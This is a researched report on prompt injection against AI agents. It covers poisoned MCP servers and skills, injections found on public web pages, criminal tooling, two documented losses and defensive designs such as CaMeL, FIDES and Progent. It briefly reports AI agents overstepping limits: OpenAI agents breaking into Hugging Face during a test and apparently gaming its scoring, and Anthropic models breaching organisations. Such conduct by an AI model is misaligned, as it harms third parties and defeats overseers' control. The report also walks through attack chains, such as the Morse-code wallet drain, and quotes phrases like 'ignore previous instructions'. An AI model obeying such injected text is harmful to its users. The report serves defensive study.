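
Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included packages from npm and PyPI (a similar library for Python), as well as MCP servers and agent skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 per cent of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. In 16 per cent, code ran as soon as someone installed or loaded the server, which is a more traditional attack.

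The 22 per cent is a share of suspicious servers, not of all MCP servers, so it isn't the chance that a server picked at random is poisoned. The magazine doesn't give the total for either group. Ox also has a commercial interest in the result. Snyk's survey of developers provides some separate evidence, with 392 confirmed injections in tool descriptions, but Snyk sells security software too. Neither company's count shows how many injections succeeded against an agent.

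Of the flagged skills, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code on installation. A scanner that checks only for malicious code would miss these attacks because the harmful instructions are in ordinary language.

Ox also reported that 67 per cent of MCP servers ran on computers controlled by their publishers, where outsiders can't check the code. The magazine doesn't specify whether that figure covers all the servers Ox examined or only the flagged ones. Running a server this way is normal for an online service and doesn't suggest bad intent. Ox could identify an owner for the source code of only 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages.

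A client can still inspect a remote server's tool descriptions, because the server has to send them. The client could save the description the user approved and ask for approval again if the text changed, which would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp attack. But the client can't monitor what the server does with the data it receives.

However, attackers may not usually change a tool after approval. Ox found that 82 per cent, presumably of the flagged servers, were already malicious in the first version it observed. Comparing versions would not have exposed these servers, so users would have needed to catch the problem before approving them.

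## How much harm has been done so far?

Reports about prompt injection mix three kinds of evidence: researchers' demonstrations of attacks on products, injected instructions found in live web pages and email, and confirmed cases of someone losing money or control of their software. Confirmed losses are by far the rarest.

Most public cases are demonstrations, including the attacks on Copilot, Comet, Atlas and GitHub's MCP server. They show that an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it on a victim. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, likewise attributes the vast majority of reporting to research and to speculation about what criminals might do.

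### Instructions on public web pages

Two studies from April 2026 searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. One of them, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), checked 1.2 billion addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. After excluding tutorials and news articles, it confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two catalogues of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

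The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system | 8,894 | Output random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Replace the task, for unclear reasons | 2,632 | Do something else instead |
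| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classed disruption as an attack, but much of it was aimed at programs that copy websites' content. Site owners placed about four-fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, and an owner who feeds nonsense to such a program is not a typical criminal. Forty-eight injections promoted job candidates, much as the hidden instruction did in David C's CV example. Of the 13 designed to extract data, nine targeted the developer's instructions and only four targeted other secrets.

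Over 5,200 trials, the researchers also had 13 models summarise pages that contained injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, in 8 per cent of trials. The rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the format preserved the page's structure. The models only had to write a summary, so the trials don't show what an agent with access to someone's accounts would have done.

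Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model judged whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people then reviewed the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts by site owners to keep AI agents away. One page was meant to send agents to another that would never finish loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others contained instructions to delete the user's files.

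Google judged the attacks unsophisticated. Its published example of data theft was a site owner's experiment, and Google found no significant use of the stronger methods that researchers had published in 2025. It found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no counts, so the November total could have been a handful of pages or thousands.

Both studies searched for known phrases, so they probably missed the best attacks. An injection written as a routine message about a company reorganisation, like the one OpenAI described, might contain none of those phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out private email, shared documents and most social media. The studies are good evidence that crude injections on public pages do little damage, but they don't show how often skilled attackers target people's inboxes.

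Forcepoint, a security company, found ten more serious injections on live sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to online services. The ten are attempts, and Forcepoint's count does not show how many had victims.

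### Criminal use

Some criminals already use injections in ordinary scams. In May 2026 Check Point Research, part of a security company, relayed reports of phishing emails with invisible text meant to mislead AI email filters. Proofpoint describes a similar case from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, in which a scam page contained instructions for AI systems that review advertisements. Both injections were meant to get a scam past a filter so that it could deceive a person. If this worked, the victim would probably report an ordinary fraud and never learn that an injection was involved.

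Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 as a share of everything the company's systems observed, to nearly 1 per cent. The rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Long prompts often contain web pages, documents or tool results, so Check Point infers that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat.

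That inference is reasonable but weak, because a user can paste in a long jailbreak, so length doesn't establish that a third party wrote the text. A detection can also be a false alarm, or an attack that would have failed anyway. Check Point cites Khodayari and colleagues' total as further evidence that injection has moved into "routine use", although only 13 of those injections sought data. Its online summary more cautiously calls the threat "more operationally relevant". Check Point also has a commercial interest here. *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), its press release for the report, promotes the company's products for controlling AI agents.

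*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were advertising tools for making injections. It relies on Proofpoint's July research, so it isn't independent confirmation. Proofpoint had found the tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. They generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections. One produces emails with white text on a white background. Another hides the injection in a meeting's agenda, and the invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it.

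An advertisement doesn't show that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and doubts that an agent would follow the instructions in one sample PDF, because of where they were placed in the file. According to Check Point's report, an earlier market for chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT, grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak.

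Proofpoint sells email security, so it benefits if customers worry about malicious email. But it also says criminals have mostly not switched to attacking AI systems, which makes its account more credible than a simple warning would be.

### Two documented losses

The clearest theft of money took place on 4 May 2026. It involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, and Bankr, a service whose AI agent makes cryptocurrency transfers. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describe the main steps:

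1. Bankr automatically created a wallet for Grok's account on X, as it does for every account that interacts with it. Whoever controls the account controls the wallet.
2. The wallet received a Bankr membership token, which apparently expanded what it could transfer.
3. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X, and Grok responded by issuing a transfer instruction to Bankr.
4. Bankr sent three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000, to the attacker.

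ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* says the attacker had donated the membership token, which would mean a stranger had increased the agent's privileges before attacking it. It also says 80 per cent of the money came back after someone identified and contacted the attacker. If so, the lasting loss was about $35,000, but ThreatCluster only compiles other outlets' news, so the figure needs better support.

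The attacker's message is gone, so outsiders can't check its wording. But Bankr itself attributed the transfer to a prompt injection, and the OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr was in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It accepted an instruction from an account with authority over the wallet, but a stranger without that authority had supplied it.

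The other well-documented case is the unauthorised release of Cline, which was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes the recovery of a deleted issue, posted on 28 January 2026, that contained an injection copied from Adnan Khan's public tests. This is strong evidence that someone other than Khan attacked the live project, but it doesn't prove that the attack obtained the credential used for the release.

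According to Rizwan, the credential still worked on 17 February because Cline had deleted the wrong one when it tried to cancel it on 9 February. The page Cline used to check its work didn't list the credential that remained active. Cline later compared its other releases since December with its own records and found no other unauthorised versions.

The release did little damage, mainly because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, although a description relayed by LWN says it has full access to the user's system. The account that posted the injection had tested a different attack on another company's practice project a day earlier, and *Agent Compromised by Agent* concludes that the account's owner was probably looking for bugs to report. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same credential to install software that stole passwords.

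AI agents can cause damage by exceeding their limits without an outsider directing them, and the total for prompt injection shouldn't include those incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents don't count as prompt injection unless someone documents an injected instruction.

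Malware that spreads through AI tools can also be miscounted as prompt injection. Check Point describes GlassWorm, a program that copied itself into MCP packages in more than 150 code repositories. It hides its code with invisible characters, so a person reviewing the package may miss it. Although the target is new, GlassWorm is not prompt injection, because its code runs without a model having to follow any instructions.

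### Why the losses are still small

The most likely explanation is that criminals have had little reason to change their methods. Proofpoint suggests that deceiving people still works well enough. Google adds that injections used to be hard to carry out and that a hijacked AI system often failed to complete the harmful action. An attacker who can persuade an employee to reveal a password gains little from learning to hijack the employee's AI assistant. This would also explain why Google found crude experiments on the web rather than the better methods researchers had already published.

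Agents' limited access has probably also reduced the harm. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine that a browser AI that can only summarise is "low-risk". The agents in both documented losses could do much more: Bankr could move money, and Cline's agent could run commands. This explanation will weaken as more people give agents access to their accounts, and it may already be much weaker than in 2024, before browser agents were widely available.

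The protections have helped. The low rates in Khodayari and colleagues' trials fit other tests in which newer models mostly ignored familiar injections. But determined attackers have beaten many of the defences that stopped those injections, so the protections can't explain why so few criminals seem to have tried harder.

Some losses have probably gone unnoticed. The Grok and Cline cases came to light partly because the evidence was public, in a record of cryptocurrency transfers and on a software library's website. If an agent leaked Anna's email to a stranger, she might never find out, or might blame a stolen password months later. Large thefts of money are harder to overlook, so undetected losses are more likely to be stolen data than stolen money.

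These explanations predict different things, and several kinds of evidence could help tell them apart:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few attackers | Makers' records show few serious injections reaching agents, even in private email |
| Little access | Losses rise when agents gain access to money or accounts, although attacks are no more frequent |
| Working protections | Makers' records show many skilled attacks, almost all of which fail |
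| Easier crimes elsewhere | Criminals try injection tools but return to ordinary phishing because it earns more |
| Undetected losses | Strangers use decoy passwords that they could have found only through an agent |

The companies that make the agents have much of this evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish how many suspected injections their agents encounter in ordinary use and how many succeed, as they already do for tests. Their records would still leave out attacks that neither the software nor the user detected. The decoys would help find those. A company could put a different false password in each of several mailboxes that only its agents read, then watch for attempts to log in with one. An attempt would show that data had leaked and from which mailbox, and investigators could then check what the agent had read before the leak.

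## Could agents have been designed so that an injection does less damage?

In most of the agents described so far, the same model reads text written by strangers and chooses the next action. If these jobs were split between two models, an injection could fool the one that reads without taking over the one that chooses actions. A design based on this idea was public 18 months before Anthropic released computer use. Researchers had built and tested several more elaborate designs by June 2025, after OpenAI released Operator but before it released ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser. All of these designs are system-level defences, in which ordinary software outside the model limits what the agent can do even when an injection fools it.

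### One model to plan and another to read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. The third part, the controller, is ordinary software that runs the tool calls and passes material between the models. If Anna asks for a summary of her latest email, the parts work together like this:

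1. The privileged model receives Anna's request and writes a tool call to fetch the email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name $VAR1. It gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email itself to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model writes an instruction to display $VAR2, and the controller shows Anna the summary.

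If the email contains an instruction to search for password-reset messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't access the mailbox. It can still write a false summary. If ChatGPT had worked this way in May 2023, Johann Rehberger's web page would have reached only a model that couldn't open the user's email.

The quarantined model's output could pass on the injection, so the controller must keep that output from the privileged model too. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list, such as a list of email categories.

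He published the proposal on 25 April 2023, a month after OpenAI announced ChatGPT's plugins. The best defence available at the time was to have the user approve each action, which he thought was "likely to catastrophically fail" because people would learn to click OK on everything. Anthropic's later experiment with permission prompts suggests that his concern was justified.

Willison also called his own solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model could undo the protection. An attacker could still use a hijacked summary to trick Anna herself, for example by telling her to paste scrambled text containing her private data into a stranger's website. Willison had no test results. In 2023 the companies had a plausible plan for a safer assistant, but nobody had shown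 that it would work well enough to sell.

### CaMeL follows each value to its source

In spring 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich pointed out a gap in the plan and presented CaMeL, a system that closes it. Willison (2025) explains both with a similar request in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Anna asks her assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

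In Willison's two-model design, the quarantined model has to read the notes to find Bob's address. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document to the wrong person, even though it never received the instruction. The attacker has changed data that the plan uses without changing the plan.

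CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. The researchers call these labels capabilities. Norm Hardy used the same word for his remedy to the confused deputy, but his capabilities were permissions to use a file. The table shows how CaMeL handles Anna's request when a hostile line in the notes replaces Bob's address.

| Step | What the system does | What the hostile line can change |
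|---|---|---|
| 1 | The privileged model turns Anna's request into a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it | Nothing, because this model receives only Anna's request |
| 2 | The interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the notes and labels them with their source | Nothing |
| 3 | The quarantined model extracts the address and the document's name, and both inherit the notes' label | The address is now the attacker's |
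| 4 | The interpreter fetches the document and records who may read it | Nothing, unless the line also gave a different document's name |
| 5 | Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients | The attacker's address is not on the trusted list, so the software asks Anna |

The program is written in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language that models already write well. Since it is complete before anyone opens the notes, a hostile line in them can't add a step to search Anna's mailbox or delete her files. If the notes contain no injection and Bob is a trusted contact, the email goes out without Anna's approval. If he is a new contact, Anna has to approve his address, and she would get a similar request for the attacker's address. CaMeL makes these requests much rarer, but when Anna gets one, the document's safety still depends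 on whether she checks the address carefully.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without it. None of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used two to three times as many tokens as the agent without it, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

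CaMeL does not cover attacks that only make the assistant write something false. The CaMeL paper also describes two ways to leak information indirectly, one of which uses an error that the attacker triggers. Still, Willison called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it relied on established security engineering rather than another model to catch attacks.

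### FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes

CaMeL's program is hard to write when the right next step depends on what an email says. FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), handles some of these tasks. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the agent can trust it and one for who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. A summary that draws on even one untrusted email is itself untrusted. If Anna and Maria may read one file, and Anna and Tom may read another, only Anna may read a summary of both:

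{Anna, Maria} ∩ {Anna, Tom} = {Anna}

The planning model's context also has a label. Once untrusted text enters the context, the software blocks any consequential tool call, such as an email to an outside address. To avoid blocking those calls, FIDES shows the planning model only variable names in place of untrusted text, much as Willison's controller does, and a quarantined model reads the text itself.

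Suppose Anna asks the assistant to check her last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails, but the software lets it send the planning model only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names into fixed fields, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. A hostile email can turn a no into a yes and create a false meeting, but it can't use that answer to tell the planning model to forward Anna's mail.

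With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in the researchers' AgentDojo test, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. But with GPT-4o and no attack under way, FIDES completed only 50 per cent of tasks on average across the four kinds of account, compared with 84 per cent for the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES did better than an ordinary agent that had to obey the same policy checks, which completed 42 per cent. That 8-point advantage rose to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled the variables better.

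Many of the tasks failed because FIDES blocks them by design. A typical banking task was to read a file and do what it said, but FIDES blocks payments after the agent has read an untrusted file. The researchers also left the yes-or-no answers out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

### Progent limits each tool call

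*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a list of rules between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive, so a rule might allow Slack messages to Alice but to nobody else. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, but it doesn't track where data came from. A developer can add it to an existing agent with a few lines of code, whereas CaMeL requires a different kind of agent.

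Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the task goes on. Software then calculates whether each change would narrow or widen the set of allowed actions. It accepts changes that narrow the set automatically, but changes that widen it need approval.

In the researchers' example, Alice asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in one of her emails. The list includes posting a summary of her recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs expanded rules that let it read her mail and post messages. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger. That instruction might lead the model that proposes the rules to request permission to send email, but this would be another expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

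On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent and left the agent about as useful as before. This test automatically approved every change that loosened Progent's rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded, and only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval. These results depend on good rules, though. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that a malicious tool result might get Progent to loosen them. The approval step is meant to prevent this, but it can't if the user accepts everything.

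Even a crude rule can prevent serious damage when an agent's job is narrow. If the Claude agent that sorted issues for Cline had not been able to run commands, an attacker could not have used an issue title to make it install their package.

### Meta's rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers, which Meta published ten days after OpenAI released Atlas. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

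- it processes untrusted content;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Willison's three conditions for data theft partly inspired the rule. Meta widened the last condition to include changes the agent makes, so the rule also covers an injection that empties Anna's inbox without sending anything out.

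Anna's assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from people she trusts. It could instead read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after she has checked the draft. Meta's own examples, also hypothetical, are a travel assistant that asks before it books, a research agent that browses without the user's accounts, and a programming agent that reads only material by known authors.

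An agent may also change its combination during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses a company's internal systems. This makes the rule more practical, but the developer has to be sure that the agent can't switch back and that an injection from the web can't cause harm after the switch.

In logged-in mode, the Atlas agent had all three properties. Logged-out mode removed its access to private accounts. The agent's confirmation requests were a form of the supervision Meta recommends, but Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it, so an agent can follow the rule and still do what an attacker wants.

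### A small test with an adaptive attack

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect against static attacks. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues warned that confidence in system-level defences rested on the same kind of evidence. They overstate this in their opening summary, as they acknowledge later in the paper, by claiming that researchers had validated every one of these designs only on static tests. Progent's developers had already attacked the model that writes its rules, and reported that the attacks succeeded roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time.

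Narisetty and colleagues repeated that experiment on a weaker agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote Progent's rules. Their adaptive injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, so that the model might widen the rules to allow it. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Accounts | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
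|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but the test was very small. It covered eight user tasks for each kind of account, one model and one handwritten injection. No attack on the office accounts worked even without Progent, so only the other 16 tasks could show whether it helped. The adaptive injection may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey, which would explain why the rate on Slack fell. They didn't try an attack that stays within the actions Progent already allows, which they consider the obvious next experiment. The work has had no peer review, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

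The result does fit the larger study by Ma and colleagues, in which defences that tracked the flow of data or restricted tool calls were more effective than filters. CaMeL was the most effective, but it usually caused the largest drop in the number of tasks the agent completed.

In the June test, Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. Shi and colleagues had found little loss when GPT-4o wrote the rules, so the use of a small model to write them in the June test may explain much of the drop.

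Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) report less favourable results for Progent in *SPILLWAY*. They ran it with three models on four kinds of account, and at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 12 combinations. They were promoting a rival design, but their count is a reminder that with an attack success rate near 1 per cent, at least one attack can still succeed in almost every combination.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

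Anna can ask her assistant to do whatever Maria requested in her latest email. A program written before the assistant opens the email can't contain the right steps, because they depend on Maria's request. If the assistant takes its steps from the email, a stranger who can alter the email, or send one that appears to come from Maria, may be able to choose them. CaMeL and similar designs can ask Anna to approve the steps, but then they depend on her attention again.

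How much this matters depends on how common such tasks are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the agent has to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any task where the data determines the tool calls or the answer. By that definition, over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks qualify. On the narrower count, AgentDojo makes a defence that simply holds the agent to its first plan look better than it should.

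Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require a change of plan. The tasks take about seven steps each and typically involve three applications and 33 tools. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in before buying. An agent that ignores all instructions in web pages can't complete that purchase.

The researchers tested nine defences with GPT-4o and judged none good enough for practical use. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent because it kept to its initial plan. Progent also lost much of its usefulness, because accurate rules are harder to write for so many tools. Classifiers did no better, and two removed so many helpful instructions that the agent completed almost nothing. Every task was of the difficult kind, so the losses would be smaller in ordinary work, but people buy agents partly for tasks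 they can't spell out in advance.

Rules are also harder to write for agents that work through a screen. A rule can allow a tool called "send Slack message" and restrict the recipient, because the recipient is one of the tool's inputs. A click's only input is a position on the screen, and clicking the same spot might open a menu on one page and buy an Xbox on another. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet protect these agents, and suggest that future rules might confine clicks to certain regions. The products that companies were racing to release, Computer use, Operator and the Atlas agent, all worked largely through clicks, so Progent would have helped much less with them than with an email assistant.

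### False content within the rules

None of these designs makes the quarantined model immune to injection. In FIDES, an email can still tell the model to return an empty summary, and Anna may conclude that she has no urgent mail. David C's job candidate, who hid an instruction in a CV, would still get an interview, because the recruiter asked the model to score the CV and a high score breaks no rule.

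Payments are a more serious case. If Anna asks her agent to pay a bill, the amount and the account number have to come from the bill. An attacker who has altered the bill will receive the payment unless the policy requires the agent to check with Anna, and the agent would then have to ask her about every new supplier.

Lim and colleagues' SPILLWAY tries to separate these cases by where in a tool's output a destination appears. Mail software puts the sender's address in a separate field, but anyone can write an address in the body of a message. SPILLWAY accepts a destination that the user named or that came from such a field, and normally rejects one that appears only in free text.

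This rule treats Bob's address in the meeting notes the same as the attacker's, so SPILLWAY first refuses to send the document to either. A second model then reviews the refusal and may reverse it if Anna's request implies both the recipient and the action. To make this safer, a filter removes suspicious passages beforehand, and the second model can never approve a destination that appeared in one of them. In one test without the filter, the second model approved a payment to the attacker when the user had asked to pay a bill.

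Lim and colleagues report that AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against SPILLWAY, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because SPILLWAY's filter has a rule for the exact markers that attack uses. Injections from a trained attacker model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average, but the researchers replayed them and did not let the model adapt to SPILLWAY. SPILLWAY also checks only where an action goes, so it doesn't stop the agent from sending false information to the right person.

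### Who writes the policies?

Every one of these designs needs someone to decide in advance what is safe. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and update policies on which recipients to trust and which data the agent may send out. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he still hadn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He doubted that ordinary users should have to think about such things, and hoped somebody would combine CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

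Yan's study supports his doubts, since setting rules in advance didn't make people stricter. A company's security staff might write better rules for its employees, whose tasks may also be more predictable.

These systems also depend on correct labels. They generally treat whatever the user types as trusted. If Anna follows a website's instructions to paste its text into her assistant, the system trusts that text as if she had written it, as Willison warned in 2023. An outside database might hold both her company's records and comments from strangers. If a developer labels the whole database as trusted, the system trusts the comments too.

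### What has reached products

It's hard to tell from outside how many products use these designs, because a company needn't publish how its agent plans or what its software checks. Microsoft has published a FIDES tutorial with code. Narisetty and colleagues refer to a "deployed form" of FIDES and warn that it treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which developers use to build agents, and to OpenHands, a finished agent. They did this themselves to show that Progent would work there, so it doesn't mean the makers adopted it.

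Some products use simpler forms of the same ideas, such as the software limits in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode resembles Willison's privileged model, because neither receives the web pages the agent has read. Unlike in Willison's design, though, Claude both reads the pages and chooses the actions.

Firefox's AI Mode, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it, roughly follows Meta's rule, because it could read a page but couldn't type into one.

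OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends limits of this kind. It points out that an agent with a valid login may have access to a system without having authority for every action there, and it advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. OpenAI could have given much the same advice when it released ChatGPT's plugins in 2023.

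## How was the warning time used, and what follows for delaying AI agents?

Preamble emailed OpenAI about prompt injection on 3 May 2022, more than ten months before the company released ChatGPT's plugins. The public learned of the flaw in September 2022, when Simon Willison named it. Warning time runs from the credible report of a flaw to the wide release of products in which it can do serious damage. Its length here depends on who received the warning and which release counts as wide. The table gives it in full months.

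| Warning | To plugins, March 2023 | To Operator, January 2025 | To Atlas, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To OpenAI, 3 May 2022 | 10 | 32 | 41 |
| To the public, 12 September 2022 | 6 | 28 | 37 |

Atlas fits the definition best because it put an agent into the everyday browser of anyone with a Mac and a suitable paid plan. The shorter counts still matter because, within eight weeks of the plugins' launch, a researcher used a web page to steal email through them.

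In May 2022 no such product existed to attack. Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, recalls in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the models were not connected to outside networks or company databases. An injection could produce forbidden text or a wrong label, but little else. Companies therefore had the warning before they gave models any tools.

Preamble kept its attack methods secret until September and applied for patents on a defence that labels tokens as trusted or untrusted. Secrecy makes sense while a maker prepares a repair, but as far as outsiders know, OpenAI had none to prepare. Judging from the dates, the secrecy may therefore mainly have delayed other researchers' work on the problem by four months. McHugh, whose company sells protection against such attacks, describes the private report as responsible disclosure.

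### What each group did with the time

OpenAI's testers found injections in the plugins before launch, and OpenAI cited this as one reason for releasing the plugins gradually. It called this iterative deployment, which means giving a product to some users, studying what happens and then expanding access.

By late 2023 Willison had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic. He told RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, that the big labs understood the problem but had no fix. Meta seemed further behind. It had just released Purple Llama, a set of safety tools for developers, with a 27-page document that mentioned prompt injection once and confused it with jailbreaking.

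Academic researchers accomplished a lot despite having little access. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection a month before the plugins came out, using an application they wrote themselves. Researchers at ETH Zürich built the AgentDojo benchmark in 2024, and some of them worked on CaMeL the following year.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software flaws, had put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications by autumn 2023, according to Preamble. The ranking gave developers a warning but no minimum level of resistance that their products had to reach.

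The earliest government warning discussed here came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. On 30 August 2023, David C warned in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that prompt injection might be inherent in the technology. In his hypothetical example, an attacker sends a bank customer a transaction request with an injection in the reference field. When the customer later asks the bank's AI assistant, "am I spending more this month?", the assistant reads the reference and sends the attacker money. He advised companies to treat language models like unfinished software, which they might not trust to make transactions for customers. Operator, released 16 months later, refused bank transfers but could buy groceries.

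In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for the work. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* came out on 17 January 2025, six days before Operator. The following January, CAISI (2026) asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents. NIST intended to use the answers for voluntary guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the request as one of several steps NIST took early that year, including a new initiative on agent standards.

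Riggs, Hamin and colleagues reviewed the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Anthropic said in its reply that it would try to be direct about where the field "lacks the tools to answer important questions". More than three years after the public warning, the US government was still collecting material for voluntary advice.

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. By then, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agents were increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies advised organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. They also suggested considering whether a repetitive task was necessary before giving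 it to an agent. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. The advice is sensible, but it isn't binding and came six months after Atlas.

Corporate buyers could have given the makers a commercial reason to wait. There is little public evidence that they did so before 2025, and more than 10,000 businesses were using Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024. In late 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner recommended that businesses ban AI browsers. Learning Library's *Gartner Recommends Banning AI Browsers* summarises a podcast on which security specialists agreed with the recommendation.

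Some US government agencies have held back from adopting AI agents, which is close to what the six security agencies recommended. But the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, blames a risk-averse culture and fears about security, and thinks the government agencies are missing out on a valuable technology.

| Date | Who | Step | Releases still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Security company | Preamble reports the flaw to OpenAI | Plugins, Operator, Atlas |
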